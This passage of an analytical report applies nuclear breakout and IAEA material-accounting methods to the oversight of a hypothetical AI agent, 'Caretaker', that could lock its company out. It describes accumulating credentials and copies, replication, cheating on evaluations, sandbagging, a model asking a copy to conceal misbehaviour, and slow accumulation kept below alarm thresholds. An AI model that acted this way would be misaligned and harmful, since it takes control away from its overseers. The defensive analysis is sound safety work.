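Some critics think breakout estimates are too alarming. The Arms Control Association points out that they often rest on worst-case assumptions and that people confuse them with the time to build a weapon. Former US officials have said that turning the nuclear material into a weapon could take about a year more. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb.

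Albright and Stricker reply that it is wrong to add the times together, because a state would start on the other parts before its uranium was ready. They are right not to add them, but jobs done in parallel take as long as the slowest one, and on the Israeli estimate another job takes longer than enrichment.

A single bomb is also a poor reason to run the risk. Brookings notes that a state with one crude device would be a target for attack but would have no reliable deterrent. FPRI separates nominal breakout time, for one bomb's worth of material, from effective breakout time, for enough material to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. A state would probably want to use some of its material in a test, which might fail, and it would need more in reserve. These are good reasons to set the target at several weapons, as Iran Watch did.

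FPRI also thinks the official breakout estimate of 12 months was too reassuring, because it assumed that Iran would leave its spare centrifuges in storage for the whole year. Brookings answers that Iran installed only about 11,000 centrifuges in its two busiest years, so installing another 13,000 would take a long time, and inspectors would notice. FPRI is less confident about measures to disable the centrifuges, because North Korea reversed similar measures faster than expected.

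The most serious objection is that the calculation covers only what the overseer knows about. A state could enrich uranium in a secret plant, which Heinonen calls a "sneak-out". Albright and Stricker report that many analysts consider this more likely than a breakout at a known site. Analysts can fix the other problems by choosing a bigger target or adding a step, but they can't adjust the formula to account for centrifuges that nobody has found.

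Breakout time also measures ability and is weak evidence of intent. Between 2019 and 2020, Iran's breakout time fell by at least half, but Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance, and the US State Department found no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

### Warning margin

Whether 12 months is long enough depends on what others have to do in that time. Heinonen compares breakout time with the time to detect a violation plus the time to act on it. The difference is the warning margin:

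Warning margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

A positive margin leaves time to stop the actor, but with a negative margin the actor can finish first even if everyone does their job.

Heinonen estimates that inspectors would need at most about two weeks to detect a violation that Iran made no effort to hide. A hidden one could take three months, because laboratories need at least two months to analyse traces of uranium collected at the sites, and a suspicious result would mean taking more samples. Albright and Stricker say that few international responses take less than 6 to 12 months to organise and carry out. Putting these estimates together gives a rough set of margins, in months:

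| Situation | Breakout | Detection | Response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal, open violation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −4 |
| Under the JCPOA, open violation | 12 | 0.5 | 6 | +5.5 |
| Under the JCPOA, hidden violation | 12 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Under the JCPOA, hidden violation, slow response | 12 | 3 | 12 | −3 |

The JCPOA improved the margin by about ten months, but a slow response to a hidden violation could still have come too late.

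The response time also depends on what governments are willing to do. FPRI argues that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, and doubts that diplomacy would work once a breakout had started. If the response takes one month, the margin was positive even before the interim deal, at about one month. On this view, the extra time was valuable mainly because it gave governments options other than bombing.

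A margin can also shrink without any clear violation. Heinonen describes a "creep-out", in which Iran slowly builds up its stock of low-enriched uranium. He complained that no IAEA report since the interim deal had shown the stock below its agreed limit. Brookings says Iran went over the limit at various times but got back under it by each deadline. Both could be true, in which case Iran's breakout time between deadlines would have been shorter than the deal was meant to ensure. FPRI adds that Iran could blame a problem at a processing plant while its stock grew. Iran would then have an ordinary excuse for every step, much as Caretaker had a ticket for every extra server.

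### Caretaker's margin turns negative

The same calculation works for an AI agent if the overseer names a specific harm, which for Caretaker is the lockout. In acquisition path analysis, IAEA staff work out the plausible sequences of steps by which a state could get one significant quantity, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. Caretaker's engineers can do the same for a lockout and estimate how long each route would take. The breakout time is the shortest of these estimates.

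The centrifuge formula needs a change, because some of an agent's work is easy to divide among copies and some isn't. For a single route, the time with *n* copies is

*T(n)* = *D* + *S* + *P*/*n*

*D* is waiting time that no amount of work can shorten, such as the wait for human approval. *S* is work that must be done in sequence, and *P* is work that copies of the agent can share. Amdahl's law is a similar rule for estimating how much faster a program will run on more processors.

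The route that avoids the owner credential uses a password-changing update and the borrowed credential that can delete backups. Caretaker can run four copies, so if this route requires 2 hours of waiting, 4 hours of sequential work and 240 hours of testing that copies could share, its breakout time is 2 + 4 + 240/4 = 66 hours. An engineer reads the logs every morning, so detection could take 24 hours. Cancelling Caretaker's access and restoring the servers would take another 4 hours, leaving a margin of 66 − 24 − 4 = 38 hours.

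On Tuesday, another engineer gives Caretaker a payment credential so that it can renew a software licence. The credential has no $500 limit. Caretaker could now rent enough servers to run 60 copies, which would cut the shared work to 4 hours and the breakout time to 10 hours, leaving a margin of −18 hours.

Caretaker renews the licence and goes back to its tickets. Nothing harmful has happened, and its logs look normal. But if it had started a lockout just after the morning check, it would have finished it that evening, long before anyone read the logs.

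The engineers could make the margin positive again in several ways, and the formula helps to compare them.

| Situation | Breakout | Detection | Response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment credential | 66 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | +38 hours |
| After it | 10 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | −18 hours |
| After it, with purchase alerts that staff read within an hour | 10 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | +5 hours |
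| After it, with a 48-hour delay on deleting backups | 58 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | +30 hours |

The delay helps most, because extra copies can't shorten it. In this respect it is like the physics that makes enrichment slow, as long as Caretaker can't switch it off. The alerts work only if Caretaker has to buy something and someone is awake to read them.

All these numbers are invented. A real company can look up its own delays and time its own responses in a drill, but it would struggle to estimate how much work a model could do and how quickly, which takes evidence about the model's skill.

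### Time horizons as a measure of skill

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to do software tasks and record how long they take. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is always shorter.

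According to METR's data file, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17.4 hours in April 2026, with a range of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was 3.1 hours. Since 2023, the 50 percent horizon of leading models has doubled about every 129 days.

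A time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, so it is not a breakout time. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also covers only work that can't be divided among copies of an agent, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

In Caretaker's formula, the time horizon matters mostly for *S*, the sequential work. If Caretaker works four times as fast as a person, its 4 hours of sequential work would take a person 16 hours. That is close to Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon, so Caretaker running on that model would have a roughly even chance of finishing the work.

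A 50 percent chance of success is little reassurance if the agent can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, but real attempts are less independent. METR found that, on tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore raise its success rate on those tasks to about two-thirds at most. Each failure also gives the overseer another chance to notice what the agent is attempting.

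The doubling time means these estimates go out of date. If a necessary step is four times too long for today's models and the trend continues, it will be within reach in under nine months. A company that relied on the step being too hard would have to check again well before then.

### When models outgrow the test

METR warns that the tasks it used for these figures give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and newer models have passed that point. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

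OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. In one task, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a 50 percent horizon of about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do, but less sense for estimating breakout time. An agent trying to lock a company out would have no reason to follow the rules, and getting around a restriction might be the quickest route. Finding a bug in a test doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company's servers, but an overseer who wants a cautious estimate should look at the higher figures too.

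In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remains exponential for some abilities, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

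Weak judgement would slow some harms more than others. Much of the work in a lockout is easy to check, for example by testing whether a password works, and models are strongest at tasks with that kind of feedback. Hiding the attempt from experienced engineers would probably take more judgement.

### Replication and parallel work

The number of copies, *n*, can change breakout time more than any other term in the formula. Whether an agent could copy itself without permission depends partly on its skill. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover getting money and compute, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, running the copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the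 20 groups, but in only 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves. They had trouble with the identity checks that some providers require and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating on their own. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the list of difficult steps is still useful. For example, Caretaker could skip an identity check if its payment credential belonged to an account that the company had already verified.

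Later assessments by METR also suggest that an agent's starting position matters. In November 2025 METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, was a low-risk improvement on earlier models, which it had judged unlikely to replicate out of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge.

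These assessments are compatible because the models had improved between them and the threats were different. An agent that escapes to the open internet has to find its own servers and money. An agent inside an AI company may already have access to both, so it would have fewer steps left.

Many copies of an AI agent can do a lot of work in a short time if someone gives them the compute. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of work for a single agent.

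OpenAI supplied the compute, and software could check the proof. An agent gathering servers in secret would have to find its own compute, and might have no such clear way to check its work. Each added copy also saves less time than the one before. Going from 4 copies to 60 saves Caretaker 56 hours, but going from 60 to 10,000 would save only about 4 more, because the waiting and the sequential work would still take 6 hours. An overseer who can't limit the number of copies can still preserve or lengthen those 6 hours.

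### Why agent estimates jump

Centrifuge programmes usually change slowly enough for analysts to keep up. Brookings' figures for Iran's busiest years work out at roughly 5,000 to 6,000 new centrifuges a year. Heinonen expected more advanced models to be 10 to 20 times as efficient, but thought Iran would need at least three years to run them on a semi-industrial scale. Analysts have been surprised, for example by Syria's secret reactor, but mostly because they failed to find something that had taken years to build.

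An agent's breakout time can change in an afternoon when a company replaces the underlying model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra can probably already do tasks 15 to 40 minutes long without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

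An improvement like this could reduce the warning margin because the agent may need less time for its work, and an overseer who relies on reading its reasoning may need more time to notice a problem. Detection can also be slower if the agent hides what it is doing. OpenAI shared incidents with METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. For Iran, Heinonen's estimate of detection time rose from two weeks to three months with concealment, but nobody has a comparable figure for agents.

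A new tool can cause a jump without any change to the model, as Caretaker's payment credential did. Changes to the software around the model can do the same. Before each evaluation, METR tries different set-ups on a small group of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. A company that skipped this step might conclude that an agent can't do something when the obstacle is a badly designed tool. If someone later fixes the tool, the agent will seem to have suddenly improved.

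Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and when it is weak, breakout times look too long. An agent that can spend more on computing power than its testers did may also be more skilled than the tests suggest. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a sceptical blog post about METR's work, cites a June 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' scores changed with the computing budget for each task. Caretaker's payment credential could therefore buy better work as well as more copies, which the formula above doesn't capture.

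Some jumps in a model's measured horizon are only corrections, with no change in the model itself. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and now gives about 12, partly because it found a mistake in its calculations, as Metavert notes.

A company should recalculate an agent's breakout time whenever it changes the model, the tools or the spending limits, instead of waiting for a scheduled review. It should also plan for the shortest breakout time in the estimated range. If Mythos Preview's horizon could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, the safety margin should hold even at 55 hours, where breakout would be fastest.

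The IAEA deals with a similar uncertainty by assuming that a state has already built and tested everything except the nuclear parts. Caretaker's engineers could likewise assume that the model has all the skill a lockout requires, and estimate the breakout time from waiting times, access and the number of copies it could run. This would sometimes overstate the danger from Caretaker, but model updates would cause fewer surprises, and the company could count most of the remaining inputs.

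## Accounting for declared resources

Every breakout estimate starts from an inventory. If Iran has more uranium than analysts think, or Caretaker has a credential its engineers have forgotten, the estimated breakout time will be too long. The IAEA uses nuclear material accountancy to check what states declare, comparing the stock a plant should have with the stock it actually has. Much of this method would work for an AI agent, although information is much harder to track than plutonium.

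### How inspectors balance the books

A plant's operator first divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where someone can measure the stock inside and everything that enters or leaves. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an area's size should depend on how accurately the operator can account for the material in it. If a large complex were a single area, a loss in one workshop could go unnoticed among the measurement errors of all the others.

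The operator records each receipt and removal, and keeps the weights and laboratory results behind each entry. Removals include shipments, waste, and plutonium that has decayed in storage. Anyone who corrects an entry must identify the original. Adding up the entries gives the book inventory, which is what the area should contain. Periodically, often once a year, the operator measures what the area actually contains. Inspectors check the records and take their own measurements.

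The difference between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700 and ships 690. It should have 510 kilograms left. If it measures 505, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kilograms. Someone may have stolen the 5 kilograms, they may be stuck in the pipes and filters, or they may never have existed because an earlier measurement was too high. The MUF can be negative, when a plant measures more plutonium than it should have according to its records.

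Material stuck in equipment, which the IAEA calls hold-up, is a persistent problem because operators mostly estimate it with models, and the errors are larger than for ordinary measurements. The problem is much smaller at places like reactors, where the material comes in separate, identifiable items such as fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count these and check that they are intact. They need the full statistical treatment for powders, liquids and gases.

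Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. Once they have measured a container, they can attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Cameras record what happens in the room between visits. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing odd, the old measurement is still valid. Inspectors then have continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record of what has happened to the material since they measured it. If the seal is broken, they have to measure the contents again because they can't tell from the seal how much is missing.

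### How large a loss has to be

Because of measurement errors, the MUF is almost never zero, even when no material has been diverted, so inspectors need a rule for when a discrepancy is cause for concern. Cochran recounts that in 1977 an IAEA advisory group proposed numerical goals for the size of loss to detect, the time allowed to detect it, the chance of detection and the rate of false alarms. The IAEA adopted them as guidelines, not requirements.

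The usual calculation treats the error in the MUF as normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If nothing is missing, the MUF will exceed 1.65σ in 5 percent of balances. An alarm set at 1.65σ therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If an amount *L* really is missing, the MUF will centre on *L* instead of zero, and

chance of an alarm = Φ(*L*/σ − 1.65)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A loss of 1.65σ has only an even chance of setting off the alarm. For a 95 percent chance, the loss must be another 1.65σ larger, or about 3.3σ in all. Inspectors who wanted fewer false alarms would have to miss more real losses. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the alarm moves to 2.33σ, and a loss must reach about 4σ for inspectors to catch it 95 percent of the time.

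The IAEA's glossary lists the errors the agency expects at different kinds of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The last column of this table shows these errors multiplied by 3.3.

| Type of plant | Expected error (σ), as a share of the material | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 1.0% |
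| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Waste storage | 25% | 83% |

An error of 1 percent can amount to a lot of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. Cochran describes a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, and says some commercial plants have ten times that capacity. Used fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so one of these large plants would separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. On a yearly balance, σ would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. The alarm threshold would be 132 kilograms. A loss would have to reach 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of being detected.

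The chance of an alarm would be 6 percent if a state took one significant quantity from that plant and 5 percent if nothing were missing, so the yearly balance would be almost useless for detecting a theft of that size. Cochran estimates that a state with a large plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, while a state with a pilot plant would need about a year. Cochran also thinks the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is about eight times too high, which would make the problem eight times worse.

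Drawing up balances more often makes sudden theft easier to detect. In one month the large plant would handle about 670 kilograms, so a 1 percent error would be 6.7 kilograms, and a loss of 22 kilograms would have a 95 percent chance of detection. The IAEA's glossary describes near-real-time accountancy, in which operators keep detailed records up to date and can draw up balances more than once a year. But twelve tests a year at a 5 percent false-alarm rate give a plant with no theft a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

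Slow diversion is harder to stop. A state that took 8 kilograms over a year would take less than 0.7 kilograms a month, about a tenth of the monthly σ. Random errors would partly cancel out if inspectors added up the months, but the error from an instrument that always reads 1 percent low would grow as steadily as a theft. Cameras and seals are more useful here because they don't depend on the amount taken. Footage of a worker carrying a can out of a storeroom is just as suspicious if the can holds only 1 kilogram.

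### Iran and the loss of continuity

Inspectors in Iran lost track of centrifuges before they lost track of the uranium. Since February 2021 they have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In June 2022 Iran decided to remove the monitoring equipment that the agency used under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had therefore lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

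Continuity can also weaken gradually. Crisis Group reports that while Iran was not responding to requests for access to monitoring equipment, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that confidence in continuity "had been declining over time".

Inspectors kept checking the uranium itself until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing. The IAEA stopped its verification work that day and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. For the overall stock, it also relied on information from Iran and the plants' past operating records.

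The figure of 440.9 is less certain than its decimal point suggests. The IAEA says it can't provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Of the four terms in the material balance, it knows only the opening stock. It also has no current count of centrifuges, so nobody can reliably calculate Iran's breakout time from inspection data.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The IAEA has since relied heavily on commercial satellite images. Early in 2026, the images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Satellite images can't show whether the vehicles carried uranium, or how much. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that the complex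 had come under illegal military attack. The United States and Israel struck Iran again on 28 February.

The IAEA has even less information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report from November in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels. Although Iran has declared the plant, inspectors cannot account for anything in it.

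AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Grossi expected inspectors to return to the enrichment sites as part of an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. Tehran said visits would happen only after a final deal. By mid-November Iran was refusing even to discuss monitoring while it faced threats of attack. It also raised concerns about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA's work must stay confidential, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has some reason to worry, because a precise record of its uranium's location would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it.

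*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites. Grossi told the IAEA's board that the only inspections in the last quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

If inspectors get back in, they can weigh whatever they find. But if they find 380 kilograms, the other 61 could be under rubble, lost in the bombing, or in another tunnel, and without continuity of knowledge, inspectors couldn't tell which from the material balance alone.

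### A ledger for an agent

Caretaker's engineers don't have to negotiate access as the IAEA does, and they could keep a ledger that treats Caretaker as its own balance area if it had its own accounts. If it shared passwords and a cloud account with three other agents, the engineers could work out what the four had together, but not what each one had.

The engineers should get the figures from the systems that issue the resources, such as cloud billing and the password manager. Caretaker could report its own holdings, but the engineers shouldn't rely only on that report, just as inspectors don't rely only on an operator's records.

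Most of what an agent holds comes in separate items, like fuel assemblies, so software can count credentials and servers exactly, with no measurement error (σ). Suppose the engineers close the accounts at the end of a month. Caretaker has rented six extra servers and left a helper running. It has also received three credentials: one to delete backups, one to enter the configuration server and one to make payments.

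| Resource | Opening | Added | Removed | Expected | Counted | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 4 | 3 issued | 0 revoked | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Servers | 40 | 6 rented | 0 returned | 46 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| Running copies | 1 | 9 started | 8 stopped | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Money spent | $0 | $5,400 | $0 refunded | $5,400 | $5,400 | $5,000 | $400 |

The expected and counted figures match in every row, so the MUF is always zero. A nuclear-style balance would show no problem, even though Caretaker has nearly everything it needs for a lockout.

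The column for need is the useful one, and it has no equivalent in the nuclear balance. To fill it in, the engineers list what each open ticket requires. The updates that justified six extra servers now require two. No open ticket involves deleting backups, entering the configuration server or paying for anything. The engineers can revoke the three credentials, return four servers and stop the helper in an afternoon.

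Reading the excess column still takes some judgement. Four spare servers at $100 each are a small waste of money. The three spare credentials are much more serious, because two of them would help with a lockout. Engineers should look first at the holdings that appear on their list of routes to the harm.

Need is harder to estimate for work than for items. Suppose Caretaker's temporary helpers normally work 260 hours a month, and the engineers' estimates are usually off by about 20 hours. The ledger can use those 20 hours as σ, and with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm goes off at 293 hours.

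The fastest route to a lockout required 240 hours of testing that copies could share. If Caretaker did all of it in one month, its helpers would work about 500 hours, and the engineers would almost certainly notice. If it did 20 hours a month for a year, the chance of an alarm in any given month would be 26 percent. Checking the yearly total would have a 97 percent chance of exposing the extra work if the engineers' errors were independent from month to month. If they made the same mistake every month, for example by overestimating how long updates take, the chance would fall to 26 percent. In either case, the testing would be finished by the time they checked the yearly total.

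An agent can't save unused server time for later, but it can save the results of computation, much as enriched uranium stores enrichment work. If Caretaker had finished its testing and kept the scripts, only the waiting and the sequential work would remain. Once someone lent it the right credentials again, its breakout time on this route would be 6 hours instead of 66. If detection and response took as long as before, the warning margin would be −22 hours.

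### What companies already record

Companies already collect much of the data for a ledger like this. Cloud providers bill for computing time and can log which credential made each request. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities in a company's directory so administrators can manage them separately from staff. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, has conventions for recording an agent's name, the tools it calls and the amount of text it processes. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically.

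These records cover what an agent is allowed to do and what it did, but somebody still has to decide what its task needed. The simplest way to help is to label every credential and server with the task's ticket number when issuing it. When the ticket closes, anything with that number becomes excess, and software can flag it without understanding the work.

The logs also need an equivalent of seals and cameras to reveal tampering. Caretaker has a command line, and an agent that can edit its own logs could hide discrepancies. The company can send the logs to a separate system that Caretaker can't change. It can also add to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. Altering an old entry would then break the chain of codes, much as opening a container breaks its seal.

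### Copies leave no gap

Nuclear accounting works because removing a kilogram of plutonium reduces the stock by a kilogram. Copying a password removes nothing, so the ledger lists seven credentials both before and after Caretaker copies one into a file.

The engineers would have to account for information differently. They could record each secret when Caretaker reads it, and treat Caretaker as holding it from then on. They wouldn't remove the entry when the file is deleted, because there might be another copy. If the secret is a password, the company could cancel the entry only by changing the password, which makes every copy useless. There is no equivalent step for a customer list, a map of the network or a copy of a model's weights.

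An agent's knowledge can also grow without any receipt. Caretaker might read ordinary logs for a month and work out when the engineers sleep and which server nobody checks. Nobody has a formula for how much an agent learns this way, whereas reactor operators can use heat output to calculate how much new plutonium a reactor has created.

This makes a gap in the records especially awkward. Suppose the logging system fails for three hours one Sunday. On Monday the engineers can recount the servers and credentials, but not what Caretaker read. The cautious response is to assume that it read everything it could reach. If it still had the credential for the configuration server that day, the engineers would have to change the passwords on 16 systems. That would take a tedious day but largely solve the problem for passwords, whereas the IAEA has no similar way to make Iran's missing uranium useless.

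### Must the inspector be as able as the inspected?

An inspector who weighs plutonium doesn't have to be better at building bombs than the state that owns it. Some people think the comparison with AI fails here, because only someone at least as capable as the agent could judge what it can do. Rost (2026) makes a version of this argument in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, saying that oversight rests on the assumption that overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable.

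Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to frontier models. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but it is barely more accurate than untrained volunteers. Its method is a trade secret, though any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if its maker disclosed it. Frontier models are harder to assess because some can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this problem.

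The argument applies to skill, which Caretaker's ledger leaves out, and to the ledger's column for need. If the model behind Caretaker deliberately performs badly in tests, the engineers will overestimate how long a lockout takes. In the need column, a very capable agent could write a convincing reason for keeping almost any credential, and an engineer who knows the network less well than Caretaker might believe it.

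But the argument doesn't apply to the whole ledger, because a simple program can count credentials no matter how clever the agent holding them is. Rost also says the problem is worst where overseers have to follow a system's reasoning, and less severe where they can intervene from outside. The evidence for the general pattern is thin, since it consists of one person's ratings of six cases. Rost acknowledges that the cases can't show whether oversight suffers because the systems are more capable or because the institutions overseeing them are less mature.

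Nuclear inspectors have also found capability harder to check than material. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who pointed out that the IAEA could not verify the full capacity of a centrifuge plant. An operator could therefore understate it and process undeclared uranium after the inspectors' monthly visit. The inspectors had limited access, and their procedures had to protect the operators' commercial secrets. Caretaker's engineers don't face those limits, but an agent might deliberately mislead them.

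The company could ask another AI model to review Caretaker's requests. This would help if the engineers couldn't follow the technical details. But a copy of the same model might share Caretaker's bad tendencies, and even a different model could make similar mistakes.

An easier test that takes no special ability can often fill in the need column. An engineer who can't tell whether Caretaker needs the credential for deleting backups can revoke it for a week and see which tickets fail.

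## Finding resources and access that were never declared

Caretaker's ledger covers only resources from the company's own systems. Suppose Caretaker uses its company email address to open a free trial account with a second cloud provider and copies some scripts there. The bills, the password manager and the count of running copies would still match the ledger, because none of them covers the second provider. Nuclear safeguards had a similar gap until 1991, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had built outside the places they were checking.

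### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq did much of its secret work in the other buildings. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, says in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the secret programme went undetected for a decade.

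Iraq's undetected nuclear weapons programme was very large. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay put its value at perhaps $5–10 billion and its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. They estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and gave the IAEA much wider powers. The first team soon located most of the uranium Iraq had previously declared, although Iraq had moved some during the bombing and buried it in farmland. A material balance would therefore have shown little sign of a weapons programme.

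The first useful clue was the electrical equipment at Tarmiya, a site where Iraq said it made transformers. Inspectors noticed that the site had needed a huge power supply and had many identical distribution cabinets. Soon after they left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Information also surfaced about a programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Veterans of the American project studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnets.

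Iraqi officials kept the second team out of the military camp where the discs had gone, and by the time they let the team in, the equipment had disappeared. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

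Within weeks Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had bought some of the uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted the rest while making fertiliser. The inspectors also found the site of a planned duplicate of the Tarmiya plant.

Thorne concludes that analysts shouldn't rule out a method because it is obsolete. Electromagnetic enrichment is inefficient, but Iraq cared more about getting a bomb than about the cost of electricity. Similarly, if Caretaker's engineers list only the routes a sensible engineer would choose, they may leave out a slow and wasteful one that nobody is watching.

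### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration on 4 May 1992, and inspections began the same month. North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods. The IAEA says inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of waste from a plant North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

One plutonium isotope decays steadily into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago someone last purified the plutonium. North Korea's samples pointed to several separation campaigns instead of one. The plutonium also didn't match the waste, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea seemed to have plutonium it hadn't declared.

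The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures missing from North Korea's declaration. According to a UN account, the structures were of a type that usually holds nuclear waste, and North Korea had planted trees to disguise them. The IAEA asked to visit, but North Korea refused, saying they were military buildings. It also rejected a formal demand for a special inspection.

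The samples were good evidence that the declaration was false, but they couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. The waste might have helped answer that, which is why the refusal mattered so much. Catching the false declaration early did not stop North Korea from later leaving the NPT and building nuclear weapons.

### How the IAEA now looks for secret sites

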